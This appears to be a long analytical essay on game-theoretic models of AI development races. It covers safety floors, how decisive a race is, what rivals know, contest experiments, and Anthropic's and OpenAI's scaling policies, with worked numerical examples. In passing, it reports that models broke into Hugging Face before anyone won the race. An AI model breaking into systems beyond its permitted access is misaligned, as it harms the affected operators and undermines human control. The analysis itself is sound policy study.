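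To match the laggard, the leader must know how much risk the laggard will take. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and the leader thinks the laggard's enmity is 0.4, so it chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the laggard's enmity is actually 0.8, the laggard can cut its own safety level to just under 0.3 and win. The leader could avoid losing if it saw the cut in time to respond, but a laggard has no reason to announce that it is skipping safety tests.

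### A leader with a safety floor

The leader in this model will lower its safety as far as it must to win. A real leader might have a safety floor, a level below which it won't go even if it loses the race. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this possibility, so the results below come from an addition to their model.

Let f be the leader's floor and e₂ the laggard's enmity, and suppose that both sides know these numbers and the capability gap. The laggard can beat a leader at its floor with a safety level just under f − Δ. By the same reasoning as before, this is worth doing if

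e₂ × f > Δ.

If the leader's safety floor f is 0.9 and the laggard's enmity e₂ is 0.5, then e₂ × f is 0.45. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard wins with a safety level just under 0.7. With a gap of 0.5, undercutting the leader isn't worth the risk to the laggard, and the leader wins with full precautions. When both sides know these values, risk tolerance therefore changes the winner only if the leader has a safety floor and its lead is small enough.

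If full precautions take ten months, with each tenth taking one month, a gap of 0.2 is a two-month lead. A leader with a floor of 0.9 then needs a lead of at least four and a half months to be safe from this laggard.

The laggard may also have a safety floor. If it refuses to go below 0.75, it can't reach the 0.7 it needs to overcome a capability gap of 0.2, and the leader wins with a safety level of almost 0.95. A laggard can win only if its floor is lower than the leader's by more than the capability gap.

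A leader that loses because of its floor does not necessarily make the world more dangerous. The table shows the outcomes for different floors when the gap is 0.2 and the laggard's enmity is 0.5.

| Leader's safety floor | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | Laggard | About 0.3 | About 70% |
| 0.7 | Laggard | About 0.5 | About 50% |
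| 0.9 | Laggard | About 0.7 | About 30% |
| 1 | Laggard | About 0.8 | About 20% |

A safety floor of 0.5 is worse than no floor, because the leader loses to a rival whose system is more dangerous than the leader's would have been. The leader also loses with a floor of 0.9, but the chance of disaster is halved, because the rival takes only as much risk as it needs to win, and it needs less when the leader is more careful. These numbers wouldn't apply to a rival that cuts safety more than it has to, for example because it thinks the danger is imaginary.

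The leader may even be better off losing. With no floor, it wins at a safety level of 0.4, which is worth 0.4 to it. With a floor of 0.9, it loses and gets (1 − e₁) × 0.7, where e₁ is its enmity toward its rival. This is 0.49 if e₁ is 0.3, and 0.35 if e₁ is 0.5. So a leader should want a high floor if it mildly dislikes its rival, but not if it strongly fears it.

These results depend heavily on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If skipping every precaution instead led to a 20 percent chance of disaster, the outcome could change in the earlier case where the gap and enmity were both 0.2 and the leader took full precautions. The laggard would have to accept only a 4 percent chance of disaster to undercut the leader. Winning would therefore be worth 0.96 to the laggard, compared with 0.8 for letting the leader win.

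The leader has to respond by cutting its own precautions, and the cuts continue until the leader has only a fifth of its precautions left and the laggard has none. The chance of disaster is then 16 percent instead of zero. The race is more dangerous even though the technology is less so, because each shortcut adds so little risk that both parties take more of them.

A safety floor is also much easier to exploit in this case. If the leader insisted on keeping at least nine-tenths of its precautions, the laggard could profitably undercut it at any gap below 0.9. Both numbers depend on the true chance of disaster, which developers and their critics dispute, so no one can use the model to work out how long a lead is enough.

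### Decisive races and what rivals know

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about teams' capabilities made races more dangerous. They compared the two versions above with a third, in which each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take the most risk there because they expect to be behind. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

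| μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Whether knowing both is more dangerous than knowing only their own depends on the parameter values, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it usually was when enmity between teams was high.

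Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that this last result depends on an unrealistic assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their model a state with a lower score still has some chance of finishing first. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

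exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 5 and 88 percent when m is 10. In the limit, as m grows to infinity, the state with the higher score always wins, as the 2013 model assumes.

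Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting precautions then improves a state's chance of winning by more. They also find that knowing a rival's capability can reduce the danger if the states learn they are far apart, since they then have less reason to compete, or increase it if they learn they are close, since they then cut precautions drastically. The increase outweighs the reduction only in very decisive races. In an example with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, knowing the rival's capability as well as one's own reduces the danger when decisiveness, m, is below about 6 and increases it when m is higher.

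This changes the 2013 model's advice for a cautious leader with a big lead. Unless the race is very decisive, such a leader may do better to show its lead than to hide it, because a laggard that knows it is far behind has less reason to gamble. As in the 2013 model, states that don't know their own capabilities are still at least as safe as states that know only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a historical example that is suggestive at best. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. It sped up because it wrongly believed it was behind, but it did so by building more missiles, which isn't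 the same as skipping precautions.

Their example of rising decisiveness, the development of the atomic bomb, is closer to the subject. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. American spending on the project grew enormously, and the share that went to safety fell.

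It isn't clear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, as most frontier models in 2026 are. But first place in the rankings changed hands repeatedly that autumn, which could mean that luck still matters or that the leading companies were very close. Their capabilities are also only partly public, because a company's best unreleased model may be months ahead of the released one that anyone can test.

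Decisiveness also affects how much a safety floor lowers the leader's chance of winning. Suppose the earlier leader, with a floor of 0.9 and a lead of 0.2, faces a laggard with an enmity of 0.5 in a race where m is 5. If both keep their safety levels at 0.9, the laggard wins about 27 percent of the time. If only the leader stays at 0.9, the laggard does best by cutting its own safety level to about 0.78, which raises its chance of winning to about 40 percent. In the 2013 model, the same laggard would cut to just under 0.7 and be certain to win. When luck matters more, the floor lowers the leader's chance of winning but doesn't make it certain to lose, and the laggard takes less risk.

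Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A state that loses the race may still have run dangerous tests along the way. Models broke into Hugging Face, for example, long before anyone had won the race. When the loser's safety level matters too, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. With two teams, unknown capabilities and μ = e = 1, the equilibrium safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if the winner and the loser contribute equally to the danger.

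In another variation, a disaster would be worse for some states than for others. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less than democracies about avoiding one. They base this on research into how each treats casualties in war, and it is only a guess about AI. They conclude that a democracy would take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, so a cautious state again partly matches a risk-tolerant one.

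### Do real developers have safety floors?

Anthropic used to have a rule that looked like a safety floor. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

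Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The promise had also been weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

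The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026 makes the company's commitments depend on its competitors. In it, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress by automating research.

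If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this commitment applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy doesn't say how many months count as significant.

In the other situation, every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

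Neither promise covers a close competitor with weak precautions, which is when a safety floor could make Anthropic lose its lead. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In the July policy it added that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the two promises don't cover, so the company's leaders at the time would decide.

In the model, Anthropic keeps a safety floor when its lead, Δ, is large and may drop it when Δ is small. A rival would find it hard to beat a leader with this rule by taking more risk. If the floor were 0.9 and the rival's enmity were 0.5, the leader would have to drop the floor once its lead fell below 0.45. If it instead treated any lead above 0.3 as large, it would keep the floor at a lead of 0.4 and lose. To choose the right point, Anthropic would have to know both its lead and its rival's risk tolerance fairly well.

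Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The floor calculations only partly support this. With a gap of 0.2 and a laggard enmity of 0.5, the argument holds for floors between 0.4 and 0.6, which let a more dangerous system win, but not for floors above 0.6, because the winning laggard is then safer than the leader would have been if it had matched the laggard.

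Anthropic could reply that a real laggard might not know how to build a safe system even with time to spare. It also says that a responsible developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research, a loss the model leaves out. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on facts about particular rivals.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the company won't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development. The framework allows an exception if a competitor releases a high-risk model, so OpenAI's rule depends on what competitors release rather than on how far ahead OpenAI is. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew immediate criticism.

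OpenAI sets four conditions on the exception, in wording that was still on its website in June 2026. Before relaxing its requirements, it would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and "still keep safeguards at a level ...". In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated by the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI says it will keep using and developing the older framework alongside the new one.

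If "more protective" means more protective than the competitor's safeguards, OpenAI's minimum safety level rises and falls with its rival's. In the model, a leader can follow such a rule and still win, as long as its safety level exceeds the laggard's by less than the capability gap. With a capability gap of 0.2 and a rival's safety level of 0.5, OpenAI could set its own as high as just under 0.7 and still win. If OpenAI is the laggard, as it was in the November rankings, the rule prevents it from overtaking a rival by taking fewer precautions.

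That is a limit on paper, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an AI safety forum, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it gives so little detail about how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards.

Companies can also be more cautious than their rules require. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company delayed early training of its next model by six weeks to make staffing and technical changes. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for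 research on later ones.

Anthropic delayed for six weeks without waiting for OpenAI or Google to do the same, so it was willing to give up some time. At its recent pace, OpenAI would have needed roughly that long to close the gap in the November rankings. But Anthropic was in first place and chose the length of the delay itself. The model predicts that a leader will use part of its lead for precautions whether or not it has a floor. A better test of whether Anthropic has one would be a delay that it expected would lose it first place.

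Amodei writes that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In principle this limits the risk it would take, but a competitor can't tell how much evidence it would take to convince him. He also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which would count in the model as high enmity toward at least some rivals.

Critics doubt that Anthropic would accept second place. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin gave the February policy change as one reason to question what the company stands for. He also cited its comment, after the White House accord on AI safety in September, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

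Those decisions show that Anthropic will accept lost revenue and delays to take precautions, but not that it would give up its lead. A company that thinks it can do safety work only while it leads has a reason to stay ahead. A competitor that tolerates more risk should therefore expect Anthropic to match at least some of its shortcuts once Anthropic's lead is small.

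## When cutting safety pays: being behind, fearing defeat and facing many rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take risks because they dread a rival's victory, not because they enjoy gambling. Other research suggests that a party's position in the race matters too. The same leaders who take full precautions while ahead might drop them once they fall behind. If so, anyone predicting who will cut safety should consider each party's position in the race as well as who leads it.

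### Gambling from behind

Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competitions for a prize, has a standard explanation for why laggards gamble. If only the order of finish counts, a party that loses by a year is no worse off than one that loses by a week. A laggard therefore gains from a plan whose possible outcomes vary widely, even if it is slower on average. The leader will win if nothing unusual happens, so it prefers a steady course.

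Suppose a laggard is two months behind, and each party's finishing date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one month. The laggard wins about 8 percent of the time. If it switches to a riskier program with a standard deviation of four months, its chance of winning rises to about 31 percent. Even if the riskier program takes a month longer on average, the laggard wins about 23 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as with the original program.

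If the two gambles turn out independently, the leader would hurt itself by making a similar switch. With both programs varying by four months, the laggard's chance would rise again, to 36 percent. But if both parties skip the same test, and the same hidden flaw delays either both or neither, the leader keeps its two-month lead. A leader that can copy the laggard's gamble exactly therefore has a good reason to do so.

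Experiments broadly support the theory. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several studies of contests, including Nieken and Sliwka (2010) and Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2023), in which participants often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. They add that the size of the effect depends on the rules of the contest and on the participants' gender and results in earlier rounds.

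Skipping precautions fits this theory only partly. It widens the spread of outcomes, because the developer either saves time or suffers a setback. But contest theory usually treats losing as the worst outcome, and a failed gamble on AI could cause a disaster that the laggard would consider worse than losing. Being behind therefore makes gambling worthwhile only if the laggard also fears defeat.

### Why only some laggards gamble

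*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, combines a state's position in the race and its fear of defeat in one model. Two states race to use a new technology, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 that both can see. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait until it understands the technology better.

A state that deploys fully uses the most powerful AI it can build. A state at level 2 can instead deploy partially, using a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 1 has only one version, so it must deploy fully or wait.

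Each deployment has three possible results:

- The state wins the race.
- It causes a disaster that harms both states.
- Nothing happens, and the race continues.

If both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version goes first. If the race continues, each state has the same fixed chance of moving up a level before the next period. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger, which is the reason to wait.

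Winning is worth 0 to a state, a disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth −e, where e is its enmity toward its rival. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. They have the same enmity and the same odds at each level, so they behave differently only because one is ahead.

A simplified version shows when the laggard will gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys, the attempt ends the race with probability a, by either a win or a disaster, and the probability of a disaster is d. Waiting is worth −e. Deploying is worth −d − (1 − a)e, because the laggard still loses if nothing happens. Deploying is therefore better if

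e × a > d.

With an enmity of 0.3 and a 50 percent chance that the attempt ends the race, the laggard accepts a disaster risk of up to 15 percent. With an enmity of 0.6, it accepts up to 30 percent. If weaker technology lowers the chance of ending the race to 10 percent, it accepts at most 6 percent at that same enmity.

Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where the laggard can also catch up. A laggard gambles only if it is capable enough to have a real chance and hostile enough to its rival to want to try. If such a laggard catches up, the danger falls, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. A weak or only mildly hostile laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up, because both states then start to deploy.

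So whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one depends on who is behind. In the paper's example, Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might. The model counts both justified and paranoid fear of defeat as enmity.

### How safer technology can raise the total risk

Stafford and colleagues also examine what happens when the technology itself becomes safer. In their low-enmity example (e = 0.3), the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Partial deployment always carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, while the risk from full deployment varies.

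If each full deployment carries a disaster risk below about 17 percent, both states deploy fully at once. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can wait, while the leader deploys partially. Above about 20 percent, both can wait, and they deploy only partially if the laggard catches up. (The simplified rule put the laggard's limit at 15 percent. In the full model it is slightly higher because waiting doesn't protect the laggard from a disaster that the leader causes.)

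The table gives the total chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the numbers in their example.

| Disaster risk per full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | About 17% |
| 18% | Deploys partially | Waits | Deploy fully | About 9% |
| 22% | Waits | Waits | Deploy partially | About 4% |

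Reducing the risk from a full deployment from 22 to 16 percent therefore makes a disaster about four times as likely. Each use is safer, but both states now use the technology sooner and in its most powerful form. Even if the risk from a full deployment fell to just over 5 percent, the lowest the example allows, the total risk would be above 5 percent, compared with 4 percent when both states were too frightened to deploy.

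Economists call this risk compensation. It works differently at high enmity, where states tolerate more danger and deploy fully even when the technology is quite risky. Because they already deploy fully, making the technology safer reduces the danger. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between mild rivals than between bitter ones, although bitter rivals never face a lower total risk than mild ones with the same technology.

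Stafford and colleagues get largely similar results if they instead assume that level 3 is no safer than the others, that there are more than two states, or that a disaster harms only the state that causes it. But where the model allows several outcomes, they always report the least dangerous one. Real states might not reach it, because each will wait only if it expects the other to wait.

The assumption that both states know the odds is harder to accept for AI. In the example, the states behave very differently at 16 and 22 percent risk, but no developer can measure the chance of a disaster that precisely. Each would act on its own estimate, so if the true risk is 22 percent but the laggard believes it is 10, the laggard may deploy even though the model predicts that it will wait.

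### What people did in an experimental race

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han compares the effects of position and temperament more directly. Players who chose Unsafe moved 1.5 steps instead of one but faced a higher risk of a setback. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants recruited online.

If both players chose Safe, each earned one unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned two. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. The loser never faced a setback.

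The race lasted nine rounds on average. In a race of that length, a player who always chose Unsafe against one who always chose Safe would earn 9 × 2.4 + 100, or 121.6 units, before allowing for setbacks. With a maximum setback risk of 10 percent, the player's expected earnings would be 121.6 × 0.9, or about 109 units. The table shows each player's expected earnings under a fixed plan.

| Maximum setback risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
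|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At 60 percent, a player whose opponent always chooses Safe does better by always choosing Safe too. But if the opponent always chooses Unsafe, the player earns about five times as much by doing the same as by always choosing Safe. Even at 90 percent, matching an opponent who always chooses Unsafe earns slightly more than staying safe. So even a player with no taste for risk should care a lot about what the opponent does.

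The table omits a less risky way to win. A player needs only one Unsafe choice to finish half a step ahead of an opponent who always chooses Safe. When the maximum setback risk is 60 percent, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds carries a risk of less than 7 percent, and the player can expect about 103 units. This works only because any lead wins the whole prize and the opponent never responds.

Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and 56 percent of the time in both other groups. Their risk preference, measured by a single choice among six coin-flip gambles ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, did not predict these choices. One choice with small stakes is a rough measure of temperament, so the result doesn't rule out an effect.

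In the simpler exploratory analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 percent of the time. But in the model that the researchers had registered in advance to test taste for risk, the estimate was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

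The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* suggests. Players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often after a round in which both had chosen Safe. But this result was barely significant when the analysis included players' first choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when it excluded them (p = 0.113). If a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect reversed, and being further ahead made the player slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

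The design also makes the effect of a player's position hard to separate from the effect of the opponent's behavior. A player falls behind in this race only if the opponent chooses Unsafe more often. A player who then chooses Unsafe may be trying to catch up, copying the opponent or retaliating. In a real race, a company can also fall behind a careful rival that has better researchers or more chips, which the experiment doesn't model.

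The experiment is modest evidence that people respond to reckless opponents when the risk is private. It doesn't settle whether being behind makes people reckless.

### How unsafe development spreads

The experiment builds on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Teams in this model tend to copy whichever behavior has earned the most rather than calculate the best response to a rival, so unsafe development can spread even if no team likes taking risks.

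Unsafe teams work r times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Suppose the final prize is large and close. If two safe teams race each other, they share the prize. Two unsafe teams share it r times as soon but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Everyone is better off safe if r(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that

p > 1 − 1/r.

Safe behavior needs a much higher risk to spread. Consider a team whose opponent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the team is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total. It also gets the prize r times as soon, but again keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Safe behavior therefore earns more only if 3r(1 − p) is less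 than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/(3r).

If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, all the teams would be better off if everyone developed safely, but unsafe development spreads anyway. Below 33 percent, unsafe development is better for the teams as a group too, at least if the model includes all the harm.

Whether cutting safety pays depends on how near the prize is. If it is very far away, speed mostly gives a team a larger share of each round's income, which may not make up for the risk of a setback. In one example with a 60 percent setback risk, unsafe teams take over when the prize is near and safe teams when it is distant. A developer that expects to reach superintelligence within two years therefore has more reason to cut safety than one that expects it to take 30, even if they have the same temperament and rivals.

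The experiment gives this theory only limited support. With the experiment's payoffs, the same two tests put the boundaries at about 13 and 66 percent. These are lower than in the example because the number of rounds didn't depend on how fast the players moved. Given these boundaries, unsafe behavior should have spread at a maximum risk of 60 percent and died out at 90, but participants chose Unsafe equally often at both. The researchers added the 10 percent group only after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted.

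### More rivals

In Han and colleagues' model, adding teams widens the range of risks at which unsafe behavior spreads even though everyone would be better off safe. If the prize is near, then with enough teams safe behavior doesn't reliably spread at any level of risk. A large group is likely to include at least one unsafe team, which can beat all the safe ones.

Temperament matters more in a crowded race for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to develop artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They warn that developers who ignore safety may succeed first. But most of those projects could never have afforded to compete with the leading companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the top two teams matter once every team's capability is known, so a careless project affects the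 race only if it is near the front.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though each of them expects to lose from AGI.

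An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, there is a 10 percent chance that it causes a disaster instead, and a disaster costs every firm 150. If n equal firms are racing, each can expect

0.9 × 100/n − 0.1 × 150 = 90/n − 15.

With three firms, each expects to gain 15. With six, each expects to break even, and with nine, each expects to lose 5. All nine would be better off if they stopped together. But each keeps racing, because a firm that stops alone gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the danger from the other eight, so it expects to lose 15 instead of 5.

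The example holds the chance of disaster at 10 percent, but in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more firms also means less safety. Their result about fragmentation depends on a fixed pool of resources. The total can grow, however, because a new AI company may bring money that would otherwise have gone to a different industry. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can either raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

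They conclude that consolidation can sometimes help. Merging companies within one country would still leave that country racing the others, so such mergers probably can't reduce the number of rivals below two while states compete.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a shared disaster, however large, doesn't stop such a race, because a party that holds back suffers the disaster anyway.

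In Tan's model, two parties decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, C the cost of deploying, s the system's safety level and D the harm that a disaster does to each party. Deploying first is worth

sV − (1 − s)D − C.

If the rival deploys first with the same safety level, the party gets no prize but still faces the risk of disaster, so its expected payoff is −(1 − s)D. Deploying first is therefore better by sV − C. The size of the disaster, D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out.

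Suppose V is 100, C is 10, s is 0.8 and D is 500. Deploying first is worth 80 − 100 − 10, or −30, and letting the rival go first is worth −100, so the party deploys even though it expects a loss. If D is 5,000, the payoffs are −930 and −1,000, and it still deploys. With these values of V, C and s, deploying first has a negative expected payoff whenever D is above 350, but the party deploys at any D. Tan calls the range where this happens the "suicide region".

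This argument is correct only if the rival is about to deploy. Tan acknowledges this when comparing the AI race with nuclear weapons. A state that doesn't launch a nuclear attack can expect the peace to continue, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. In the AI race, Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate by default.

A small change to the model shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that if the party waits, its rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody deploys and both get 0. Deploying first is then better only if

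sV − C > (1 − q)(1 − s)D.

With D at 500, the party should deploy if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that its rival otherwise will. That threshold rises to 93 percent with D at 5,000 and to 99.3 percent with D at 50,000. So a worse disaster deters deployment unless each party is almost certain that the other will deploy regardless. That certainty can also be self-fulfilling, because both parties will deploy if each expects the other to, even though both could wait if each expected the other to wait.

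Tan also considers a party that thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Its gain from deploying first is then

sV − C + D × (s − s₂),

where s₂ is the rival's safety level. If s is 0.8, s₂ is 0.7 and D is 500, the last term adds 50 to the original gain of 70. With D at 5,000, it adds 500. The party most worried about a disaster therefore has the strongest reason to hurry. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

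By the same formula, a party that thinks its rival is safer does better to hold back. If s₂ is 0.95 and D is 500, deploying first is worse by 5, and with D at 5,000 it is worse by 680. If both parties agreed about whose system was safer, the prospect of a large enough disaster would make the less safe one hold back. Both hurry only if each believes it is the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. In Tan's model, a shared and credible way to measure safety could therefore slow the race more than another warning about how bad a disaster would be.

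For cutting safety to pay, the prize also has to go almost entirely to the winner. If the loser got 45 percent of its value, the winner of a safe race would get only 10 points more than the loser. With a safety level of 0.8, that advantage is worth 8, less than the cost of deploying. In 2026 the leading AI companies all sold models profitably enough to stay in the race after losing first place, so winner-takes-all doesn't describe the current market and is an assumption about some future system.

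Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work after the July incidents, which is some evidence against this, but they resumed most of it within weeks.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm advances beyond what safety knowledge can handle, both firms face a continuing chance of disaster, which grows with that gap. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can't keep racing forever in any equilibrium. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing (deliberately slowing down so that precautions can keep up) is possible.

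The main difference from Tan's model is that the firms choose their pace repeatedly and can respond to each other. A firm that speeds up may provoke its rival into speeding up too, and then faces the extra danger. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the game, so there is no later behavior to influence.

AI development in 2026 looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's race than Tan's. Companies release several models a year, watch their competitors and sometimes pause. It would become more like Tan's race if the parties came to believe that the next system would give its owner a permanent advantage, because a rival's later response would matter little. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities before deploying them, since a firm may respond to a rival's sprint too late.

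## When a threat to keep racing is credible

A party that can't win the race on speed might still gain a concession by telling its rival that it will keep racing whatever the danger. Nuclear strategists spent decades on the similar problem of how to make a threat credible when carrying it out would be suicidal.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's answer was the rocking boat, a threat of possible rather than certain disaster. In another of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This works only because the danger rises gradually with speed. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the driver would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it. The driver also has to endanger himself before the hitchhiker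 has time to obey, so the early risk must be small enough for him to bear.

A government that says it *may* retaliate, and keeps the choice for itself, admits that it may decide not to. Schelling's ideal device for removing that choice is a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, each time with a known chance of starting a total war, and nobody can stop it until the opponent complies. Governments have no such box, but they make decisions in a hurry, with poor information and through officials who disagree, so they can't be sure where a crisis will lead.

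A threat of this kind can remain credible after an opponent ignores it. If the opponent goes ahead and no war follows, the risk may still have been as high as everyone thought, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

A developer that trains more and more capable models with weak precautions creates a similar risk. It only has to keep working while its rival worries that the work will go wrong, without wanting a disaster or being willing to cause one on purpose.

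### Critical risk

The amount of risk a party will run depends on what it gets if it gives way. Let W be its payoff from winning, Y its payoff from yielding and D its payoff from a disaster. If it is sure that its rival will yield after both have run a risk r of disaster, holding out is worth

(1 − r)W + rD.

This is at least as good as yielding when

r ≤ (W − Y)/(W − D).

The right-hand side is the party's critical risk. Powell derives the same limit in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) and calls it resolve.

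If winning is worth 1 (W) and disaster 0 (D), a party that gets 0.6 from yielding accepts a risk of disaster of up to 40 percent, while a party that gets only 0.1 accepts up to 90 percent. Both assign the same values to winning and disaster, but the second finds defeat much harder to bear. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, critical risk equals enmity when the rival's system is certain to be safe.

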